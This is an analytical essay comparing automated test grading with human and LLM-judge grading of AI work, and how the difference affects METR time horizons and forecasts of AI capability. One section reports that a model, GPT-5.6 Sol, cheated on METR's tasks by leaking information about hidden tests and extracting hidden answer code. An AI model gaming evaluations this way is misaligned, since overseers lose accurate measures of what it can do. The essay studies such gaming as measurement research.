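Suppose the owner of a bakery asks for a report on whether to open a second shop. The report estimates sales and costs, calculates that the shop would break even in two years, and cites a survey of local shoppers. But the survey does not exist, and the report assumes that all the customers would be new, when half of them already buy from the first shop. It also never discusses whether the owner could run both shops without hiring a manager, which is mainly what she wanted to know.

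This report would get full marks on a checklist that requires a sales estimate, a break-even date and cited sources. The checklist would catch the faults only if its author had thought of them in advance. The report would also match a reference answer of "yes, open the shop", whatever its reasoning. An LLM judge might flag the assumption about customers, but it can't detect that the survey is invented unless it can search for it, and it can't check the report against what the owner wanted unless somebody supplies that information.

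Some real graders can miss the same problems. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of simulated business projects. For its checklist, the judge sees only the submitted files and is told not to fail an item just because it can't check a cited source. It checks only whether citations are present, specific and well formed. This is fair to honest work, but a well-formatted citation to an invented source could pass.

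Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, has 44 to 90 pass-or-fail criteria per task. Artificial Analysis added a separate check for invented facts after studies by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, found that such facts often determined which of two otherwise thorough answers experts preferred. One serious invented fact now reduces the task's score to zero. The check compares the work with the case documents but does not verify citations to statutes or court decisions.

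### Two papers reviewed by the people who asked the questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model has seen. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

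The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People intervened only to patch a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents would probably have scored well on a benchmark that checked whether the experiments ran, but the researchers gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

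They objected mostly to the research itself. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute found the experiments on personas bizarre. The agent had apparently hand-picked the traits it studied, and did little to justify its small training set. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the other agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which he called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both found the writing so dense that they couldn't tell what mattered. They also gave the agents some credit, noting that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas.

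The papers also received automatic verdicts, because the agents could send drafts to AI reviewers. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never accepted a draft. It usually gave a "weak reject", a milder verdict than the authors gave. It raised many of the same objections, but listed the most damaging ones alongside minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

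Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how accurate the AI reviewers are. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked as accurate as one that recognised quality.

The human verdicts also have limits. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the evaluation. They were not given human papers as well, which would have helped show how strict they were. That matters because conference reviewing is noisy. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions, the results implied that a second round would reject about half of the accepted papers. By comparison, METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human fixes that had already been merged. Still, scores of 1 and 2 from confident reviewers are hard to explain by noise alone.

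Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the second question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex harness. This agent used real-world data, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial examples, but it spent its budget in just over two days and again ran experiments too small to support firm conclusions. Both models already have successors, and two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail.

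### GDPval, with human and automatic graders

Larger samples exist for office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. For each of 220 public tasks, professionals in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled work, such as spreadsheets or slide decks, made by models and by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5.

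OpenAI counts full agreement when two graders make the same choice, half when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and none when they pick opposite winners. By this measure, the automated grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50%, so the automated grader was about 16 points better than chance, and a second professional about 21 points.

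Agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's, and these easy cases raise both numbers. The automated grader agreed less with the professionals on the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably, for example when they needed internet access. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading.

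These numbers are not comparable to a merge rate, because the graders chose the better piece of work and did not decide whether they would use it. An unusable spreadsheet can beat a worse one made by a person, and a usable one can lose to an excellent one.

Artificial Analysis runs a variant, GDPval-AA, which uses the same tasks but takes people out of the grading:

| | GDPval | GDPval-AA v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
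| Who judges | Professionals in the occupation | One of three language models, chosen for each comparison |
| What a model's work competes with | A human professional's work | Another model's work |
| Result | How often the model wins or ties | An Elo rating, calculated as in chess from who beats whom |

The three judges are GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's preference for its own developer's models, but not the effect of weaknesses they share. The rating also has no human reference point. Artificial Analysis sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 and rates the other models relative to it, so a rising rating shows that a model beats other models more often, but doesn't show whether a client would accept its work.

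METR suspects that its lesson from SWE-bench Verified also applies to the benchmarks GDPval-AA and UpBench when people use the scores to judge how useful agents would be at work, but its study covered only code. Professionals could test this by judging some of the same pairs as the three models, with human work mixed in, and saying which pieces they would accept.

### Financial models that need rebuilding

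The closest parallel to METR's maintainers is in finance. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had experts grade spreadsheets that forecast a company's finances or value a takeover. The ten tasks took human professionals an average of 18 hours each. The experts used a detailed rubric and noted when rebuilding a spreadsheet would be quicker than revising it.

| Who made the spreadsheets | Average expert score | Quicker to rebuild |
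|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 77.2% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 6 of 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 earned about four-fifths of the professionals' average score, but more than half of its spreadsheets weren't worth repairing. The sample is small, but it shows that an average score can give little indication of how much work is unacceptable. An automatic judge that matched the experts' marks perfectly would have produced the same average, with the same limitation.

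Without the rubric, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the AI judge, gave scores that had a correlation of only 0.20 with the experts', where 1 would be a perfect match in relative terms and 0 no relationship. With the rubric, the correlation rose to 0.62, but the judge still consistently gave agents higher scores than the experts did. It also favoured its own work so strongly that Krumdick and colleagues left Sonnet 4.6 out of one comparison of the agents.

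The rubric has one rule that resembles a maintainer's blocker. A spreadsheet fails outright if, for example, it contains only typed-in numbers and no formulas. Such a file could show the right totals, but they wouldn't update if a banker changed the interest rate. A function that lists the tested years instead of calculating leap years has the same flaw.

### Legal work

The best real-world standard in law comes from an official exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models of 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1, the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part, in which candidates draft a judgment. The automatic marks often differed from those of the examining committee, which graded the models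 as it graded human candidates.

An automated judge that has a reference answer can be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters compared answers to legal questions with the official answers. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge wrongly failed 10.8% and wrongly passed 0.9%, so it marked 62% of the answers correct, while the raters marked 72% correct. Some of the answers it failed were right but less specific than the official one.

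Model judges are often good at deciding whether work meets a single criterion. *PRBench* (2025) had experts and models check answers on law and finance against rubrics. Two of the models agreed with the experts (Cohen's kappa of about 0.60) about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.59). *LexRubric* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.589 between a model judge and three legal experts.

This evidence supports automatic marking only when the rubric is good. If the bakery rubric requires a cited survey, an expert and a judge can agree perfectly that the report cites one.

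*Vibe Patenting* (2026) compared an LLM judge's scores with a patent attorney's on the same drafts. The overall correlation was 0.717, but it was only 0.103 for the strength of the claims. The claims are the most important part of a patent because they define what the owner can stop others from doing. The judge's scores for figures and disclosure tracked the attorney's better, but were systematically too high. Only one attorney took part, so some of the disagreement may reflect that person's taste.

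### Do people agree with a grade once they see it?

Some studies ask people whether an automatic grade is reasonable, which gives a more favourable result than comparing it with a grade they gave independently. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people who had graded in business schools wrote their own rubrics and marked answers to case studies before seeing the automatic marks. Their marks had a correlation of 0.54 with the automatic ones, but when they saw the automatic marks, they rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable.

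Both results can be true because several marks may be defensible for the same answer. The human graders did not agree on a single score. But when a decision depends on the mark, a "mainly acceptable" mark can still fall on the wrong side of the cutoff.

The same caution applies to *BriefMe* (2025), in which experts judged ratings of legal writing and preferred the LLM judge's to those of human assessors. For one task, summarising arguments, the judge's ratings averaged 4.6 out of 5, while the human assessors' averages ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. Professionals therefore don't always find automatic grading worse. But the judge also gave a written justification with each rating, which may have made its ratings more convincing.

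### Student projects marked far too low

The most recent comparison has the largest errors. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared automatic marks for 56 student projects with the marks that teaching assistants had given them, out of 100 points:

| Grader | Average difference from the teaching assistants | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
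| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 | 0.46 |

Claude Opus 5.5's marks correlated most strongly with the teaching assistants' marks, so it was relatively good at telling better projects from worse ones, but it marked them 41 points too low on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's marks were closest on average, but it was the worst at telling projects apart.

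The teaching assistants may have been too lenient with students. The automatic graders also lacked a report on whether each project's code ran, and used a slightly different rubric. Students did these projects, so the results don't show how the same graders would judge agents' work.

Researchers can adjust a judge model to match people. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) reports total marks within 10% of human marks, after its researchers changed the prompts and settings wherever the two differed. That may be good enough for one course, but researchers would need to repeat the adjustment for a new judge model or a different kind of work.

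### Reviews of scientific papers

Research is easier to study than most professional work because conferences provide human verdicts on thousands of papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) had three language models review 300 submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. All three gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones. Gemini was generally more generous and rated some rejected papers highly. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to human reviewers on rejected and ordinary accepted papers, but rated the papers chosen for talks lower than the human reviewers did.

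Recognising the broad difference between accepted and rejected papers is fairly easy, but an agent that revises its own paper needs a reviewer that finds the right faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The AI reviewers raised significant points more often than the best human reviewer of a paper, but a larger share of their points were wrong.

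AI reviewers may also prefer AI writing. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), reviewers built on different language models gave higher scores to papers that language models had written. People then compared human and AI papers on the same topics, using the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers' scores differed most. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%.

Fifteen pairs chosen for their extreme scores can't show how common such reversals are. But if the preference is general, automatic reviewers would overrate agents' papers compared with human ones. GDPval-AA largely avoids this bias because it compares only work by models, which also means it can't show how that work compares with a person's.

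## How much shorter are time horizons when people do the grading?

Only one study has measured time horizons with both tests and people grading the same work, and the horizons were 2 to 20 times shorter when people did the grading. METR reported this comparison in an appendix to its March 2026 study of five models released between June 2024 and September 2025. For the typical model, replacing the hidden tests with maintainers' decisions cut the 50% time horizon about sixfold, from more than half an hour to a few minutes. This ratio is much less certain than the gap of 24 percentage points, because the method that converts success rates into minutes magnifies small errors. The ratio also comes only from short repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Nobody seems to have had people regrade the tasks behind METR's well-known published horizons.

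### How successes and failures become a length of time

METR runs each model about eight times on each of its own tasks, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The paper that introduced the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), combined HCAST and RE-Bench with 66 new, shorter tasks and estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

The curve that METR fits to the results is logistic, which means that it is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, so it can represent a probability. Two statisticians at Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's version like this:

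log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a person needs, and p is the model's chance of success on tasks of that length. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), which is 4 when p is 80% and 1 when p is 50%. A larger α means a more capable model. Each time the task length doubles, the logarithm of the odds falls by β, so a larger β means that success drops off faster as tasks get longer.

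At 50% success, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so α equals β × log₂(t) and the horizon t is 2 to the power α/β. With α = 4.13 and β = 0.7, the horizon is about 60 minutes. The same curve reaches 80% success at 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. That ratio is realistic. On METR's tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours.

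Now suppose that a reviewer reads all the work that passes the tests and accepts half of it, whatever the length of the task.

| Time a person needs | Passes the tests | Passes and is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 40% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 33% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 25% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 17% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 10% |

A logistic curve fitted to the last column, with the same number of tasks at each length, crosses 50% at about 9 minutes. Halving the success rate made the horizon between six and seven times shorter.

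The 9-minute horizon is partly an artifact of the formula, though, which assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. A reviewer who rejects half of all passing work will never accept more than 50% of attempts, even on tasks that take a person ten seconds, but the formula still gives a task length at which success is 50%. METR's maintainers accepted 39% of the agents' test-passing patches and only 68% of human fixes, so METR's horizons have some of the same problem unless maintainers accept nearly all work on very short tasks.

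### Five models under two graders

For each model, METR fitted one curve to the hidden test results and another to the maintainers' decisions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Horizon under hidden tests | Horizon under maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
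| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

METR writes that the tests overstate the horizon by "roughly" seven times, but this figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, which METR offers as an example. The rounded minutes give a ratio of 6.25, and the unrounded ones may give one closer to 7. The figure is a fair summary of the table, since the median of the five ratios is also 6.25, but the ratios for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 differ tenfold.

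Much of that spread could come from rounding and chance. GPT-5's 2 minutes could have been anything from 1.5 to 2.5 before rounding, so rounding alone allows a ratio between 15 and 26. Still, GPT-5 has the second-longest horizon when tests do the grading, but ties with a model released more than a year earlier when maintainers do. The maintainers' complaints about its untidy code may explain part of this, since rejecting code for its style lowers a horizon as much as rejecting code that doesn't work.

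In the appendix, METR labels the average difference between the two graders "27.5 hrs" on its chart of horizons by release date, but the unit is almost certainly minutes. The five differences in the table are 2, 25, 31, 37 and 42 minutes, which average 27.4 minutes, and the longest horizon under either grader is 50 minutes.

### Why the ratios are rough

METR calls the overstatement its most robust finding about time horizons. The direction is hard to doubt because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected by the maintainers, so their success rate could not be higher than the tests' at any task length. The size of the ratio is less certain.

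METR mentions merge decisions but not the golden baseline when describing the fit. If the curves use the raw decisions, an 8-minute horizon is the length at which maintainers would merge half of the model's patches, although they merged only 68% of the human ones. To compare the model with people, the right crossing point would be 34%, half of 68%. Using it would make the maintainers' horizons roughly two to three times longer, for slopes between 0.45 and 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would go from 8 minutes to between 15 and 25, and its ratio would fall from 6 to 2 or 3.

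The task lengths are also crude, because METR used the benchmark's own estimates instead of timing people on these issues. The estimates come as ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR replaced each range with its geometric mean, the square root of the two ends multiplied together. An issue in that range counts as 30 minutes in the fit, whether it needs 16 minutes or 59.

The tasks had only a few distinct lengths, all close together, so METR had to extend the curves beyond the data to find the 50% point. The problem is worst for the maintainers' curves, because maintainers merged only about 23% of the patches overall, far below 50%. A hypothetical example with two groups of tasks shows how unstable this extrapolation is. Maintainers merge 17% of the patches for 30-minute tasks, and the table gives three possible rates for 8-minute tasks.

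| Merged on 8-minute tasks | Merged on 30-minute tasks | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17% | 5.1 minutes |
| 35% | 17% | 3.4 minutes |
| 30% | 17% | 1.8 minutes |

If there were 40 tasks in the short group, each step in the first column would be two patches. A model's horizon can therefore drop from 5 minutes to 2 because a reviewer graded more strictly, so the order of the four lowest horizons in METR's results (2, 2, 4 and 6 minutes) means very little.

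Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's 228 tasks gives another reason not to read too much into these minutes. They used the data to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with task length, whereas METR assumed that each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Their model predicted held-out results better than METR's. They found that difficulty was almost flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

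All five maintainer-graded horizons lie in the flat region, and the later four test-graded ones lie just above it. If success varies with task length on SWE-bench issues as it does on METR's tasks, most of the fall from 50 minutes to 8 covers a range where length hardly affects success, so a sixfold shorter horizon doesn't mean the model is close to six times less capable. Nobody has checked whether this holds for SWE-bench issues, which have less precise human times and a narrower range of lengths than METR's tasks.

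The trend is even weaker evidence. METR found that the time horizon's doubling time was 9.8 months shorter when tests did the grading than when maintainers did. The 95% interval runs from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer, which METR says is so wide that it is "hard to take seriously".

The interval is so lopsided because, when growth is close to zero, a small drop in the growth rate greatly lengthens the doubling time. A horizon that grows by a tenth of a doubling each year takes 120 months to double, and one that grows by a twentieth takes 240.

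A straight line fitted to the rounded time horizons on a logarithmic scale gives a doubling time of about 4 months when tests do the grading and 14 months when maintainers do, a difference close to METR's. Leaving out GPT-5 shortens the maintainer figure to about 8 months and barely changes the test figure, so that one model accounts for more than half of the apparent difference in doubling time.

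### Does the ratio carry over to METR's own tasks?

The horizons that people usually quote come from METR's own tasks. The two sets of tasks give different horizons even when a program grades both, so dividing the usual figures by seven may not be valid. METR's January 2026 estimates include three of the same models, and an older version of its task set covers Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | SWE-bench issues, hidden tests | METR's tasks, automatic scoring (95% interval) |
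|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 101 minutes (58 to 170) |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 122 minutes (59 to 252), older task set |

GPT-5's horizon is more than five times as long on METR's tasks as on the SWE-bench issues. The ratio of METR's 214 minutes to the maintainers' 2 minutes is 107, but a factor of five in that ratio has nothing to do with who did the grading. It could come from the tasks, the way their lengths were estimated, or the harness.

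METR has long acknowledged that its tasks are tidier than real work. Its list of differences, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, starts with automatic scoring, which restricts the format of solutions and so tends to make tasks less open-ended, with less need for value judgments. Few of the tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes heavily. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the time horizons about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

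But a task can be easy to score because the score covers most of what matters. METR's set includes tasks such as "train this classifier". A customer who wants a program to sort images cares mostly about its accuracy on new ones, so a reviewer who read the code would probably accept an accurate program. The set also includes "implement this function", where a reviewer could raise all the objections that METR's maintainers raised. The penalty for human grading is therefore probably smaller on METR's tasks than on SWE-bench, though it is unlikely to be zero.

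The earlier example roughly illustrates how different penalties would change a 60-minute horizon, assuming that reviewers accept the same share of passing work at every task length.

| Share of passing work that reviewers accept | Fitted horizon |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60 minutes |
| 90% | 46 minutes |
| 75% | 28 minutes |
| 58% (METR's maintainers, adjusted) | 14 minutes |

Rejecting only a quarter of the passing work would halve the time horizon. These numbers depend on the task lengths in the set, and the 14-minute crossing point is again outside the range of the data.

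Human grading would also change the measured length of the tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four engineers usually attempt each METR task, and METR averages the times of those whose work the scorer passes. For the 29% of tasks with no valid measurement, METR uses an expert's estimate. The scorer's verdicts therefore affect both the model's success rate and the task lengths. If a demanding reviewer replaced the scorer, people would also need longer, because they would have to write documentation and tidy their code. A task that now counts as 60 minutes might count as 80. The model would succeed less often, but the tasks would count as longer, which would offset part of the drop in its time horizon.

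METR's August 2025 study comes closest to linking the two sets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of attempts (±19 points) at 18 real issues that had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. Its horizon on METR's tasks is about an hour, and with the slope of 0.7, the curve predicts 43% success on 78-minute tasks, which is well within that interval. METR calls this substantial evidence that the core work in real issues is no harder than HCAST tasks of about an hour.

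The times for HCAST come from contractors who were new to the task, whereas the 1.3 hours for the real issues comes from people who knew their project well. This seems to make the real issues harder than their times suggest, because newcomers would have needed more than 1.3 hours for them. If they had been timed the way HCAST's tasks were, they would count as longer tasks, and 38% success on them would be better than it looks. METR mentions the difference in a footnote but expects it to make the real issues the easier set.

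When METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's patches, they found none that was mergeable. A curve can't be fitted to 15 failures, but they still limit how long the horizon could be. The 95% interval for the success rate reaches about 22%. With a slope of 0.7, a model that succeeds 22% of the time on 78-minute tasks has a horizon of about 22 minutes, so a human-graded horizon for these issues would probably be shorter than that, at most about a third of the hour measured with automatic scoring. The same model's horizon on the SWE-bench issues was also shorter under human grading, at 6 minutes under the maintainers compared with 31 under the tests. Unlike the maintainers, however, METR's staff also rejected patches for missing tests.

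METR could settle the question by having people review a sample of the attempts that its scorers passed. It already knows that some of its scorers were faulty. For the January 2026 version, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or models could easily exploit the scoring. These changes, together with 73 added tasks, raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. These revisions are large, but smaller than most of the differences between grading by tests and grading by maintainers.

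### One model, three horizons

In June 2026, the scoring rule made an even bigger difference on METR's own tasks. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

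An automatic scorer passes such an attempt, because the submitted answer is right. METR therefore had to decide how to count it, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR counts detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

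The longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest, a bigger ratio than the one between GPT-5's time horizons when graded by tests and by maintainers. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

A few long tasks can move the result this much. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. These tasks determine where a strong model's curve crosses 50%. Once METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of them.

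None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting an exploit as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be false, so 11.3 hours could be too low. But METR can only penalise the cheating it detects, and any it missed would make that figure too high. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the problem may lie in the tasks.

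METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and scores on other benchmarks that OpenAI shared. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Correcting time horizons for cheating takes less judgment about taste than correcting them for maintainers' refusals. One maintainer may refuse a patch over its style when another might accept it, but copying a hidden answer is wrong under any reading of the task. The size of the correction for cheating varies more from model to model, though, since one model may cheat constantly and the next hardly at all.

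### The newest measurements

According to Nguyen and Fithian, the original plot of METR's horizons ended with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), evaluates public models on abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and that METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

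Some of the new work has to be judged by people. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. A 50% time horizon wouldn't exist for this task, since a success rate of zero at every length never reaches 50%. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that time horizons on real work are much shorter than those on METR's tasks. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded in October on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through the midpoints of those ranges gives a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. The success rate varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25%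 for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Two hours is about a seventh of the 16 or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, which looks similar to the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That similarity doesn't show that the grader is responsible. Naam points out that METR's task lengths are based on how long generally skilled programmers take, and that METR knew an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume experts, that difference in speed alone could explain the sevenfold gap.

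Naam argues that the real difference is larger. He estimates that at 80% success, agents manage tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. But METR did not measure those horizons. They are predictions from a general capability index, so they contain prediction error as well as any grading error. Separating the causes of the gap would require testing 2026 models on a single set of tasks, timed with the same people and graded both by automated tests and by people.

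## What does the gap change in forecasts of AI capability?

If tests overstate time horizons by a constant factor of seven, forecasts that use those horizons without correcting them are 8 to 20 months too early, depending on how fast horizons grow. If the factor increases every year, the error would be much larger, and if it shrinks, the error might soon stop mattering. We can't yet tell from the data whether the factor is constant, growing or shrinking. Published forecasting models do allow for the difference between test-scored tasks and real work, but they mostly rely on their builders' guesses to do so.

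### If the ratio stays the same

Suppose a model has a time horizon of 16 hours when tests grade its work and a seventh of that, about 2.3 hours, when people do. To reach 128 hours, about three weeks of work, the horizon must double 3 times from 16 hours or 5.8 times from 2.3 hours. The difference of 2.8 doublings is the base-2 logarithm of 7, so it would be the same for any threshold.

In general, a constant ratio r delays every threshold by log₂(r) doublings. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the delay in months:

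| Ratio between the horizons | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 7 | 8 | 11 | 20 |
| 20 | 13 | 17 | 30 |

The ratio of 7 is METR's rounded figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of five models whose ratios ranged from 2 to 20. Adjusting for the maintainers' strictness lowers that model's ratio to 2 or 3, which would mean a delay of 3 to 11 months. The ratio is probably also smaller on METR's own tasks.

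In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019. It rounds the last figure to seven months, and using the exact number would shorten the 20-month delay to 18 months. The four-month estimate is Daniel Kokotajlo's, from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as automating all coding. His colleague Eli Lifland estimates 4.5 months.

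A gap that stays at a fixed ratio matters less when time horizons grow faster. Joel Becker's argument that progress would soon close a gap of two to ten times depends on this. With his doubling times of three to six months, closing the gap would take 3 to 20 months.

A constant ratio also leaves the growth rate unchanged, and that rate is what METR's researchers care about most. In a January 2026 note on METR's website about the limits of time horizons, a main author of the original paper stands by the long-run trend and its extrapolation to a one-month horizon in 2030, but not by the exact horizon of any model (METR, 2026). A constant factor of seven would delay the one-month horizon to 2031 or 2032.

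A large ratio between two time horizons can persist while both grow. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. If horizons double every four months, computer use is 21 to 27 months behind. This is only an analogy for the gap between passing tests and producing acceptable work, because it compares kinds of task rather than kinds of grader.

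### If the ratio grows or shrinks

If horizons doubled every 4 months under tests but every 6 months under human review, they would double three times a year under tests and twice under review, so the ratio between them would double each year, from 7 to 14 to 28. If horizons under review instead doubled every 3 months, the ratio would halve each year and reach 1 after about 2.8 years.

This table gives the number of months until a model's horizon reaches a given length, starting from 16 hours under tests and a ratio of 7:

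| Horizon to reach | Under tests | Under review, constant ratio | Under review, growing ratio | Under review, shrinking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 hours (about three weeks of work) | 12 | 23 | 35 | 17 |
| 2,048 hours (about a year of work) | 28 | 39 | 59 | 29 |

If the ratio stays constant, the delay is 11 months for both horizons. If it grows, the delay is 23 months for the shorter horizon and 31 for the longer one, and each further doubling of the horizon adds 2 months. If it shrinks, the delay falls from 5 months for the shorter horizon to 1 for the longer one. For distant thresholds, whether the ratio is growing or shrinking therefore matters more than its current size.

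There are two reasons to expect the gap to grow. Developers can train models on anything a program can score, so a benchmark would overstate real-world ability unless its tasks were more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which METR considers hard to achieve. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt also says he thinks models' "taste", meaning good judgment where the right choice isn't obvious, improves substantially more slowly than their general ability as agents. He considers weak taste a major obstacle to good code quality even when the task is well specified.

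The ratio could also grow because longer tasks give reviewers more to object to. In the formula for time horizons, the log-odds of success fall by β each time the task length doubles. Suppose β is 0.7 under tests and 1.05 under review, and a year of progress adds 2.1 to the log-odds under both graders. The horizon then doubles 2.1 / 0.7 = 3 times a year under tests and 2.1 / 1.05 = 2 times a year under review. These are the rates in the growing case, even though the log-odds rose equally under both graders at every task length.

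Other evidence suggests that the ratio is stable or shrinking. Greenblatt estimates that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and doesn't think this difference is growing rapidly. The estimate is one researcher's judgment and covers every difference between the two sets of tasks. The ratio would shrink if training on code quality worked better than training on tests.

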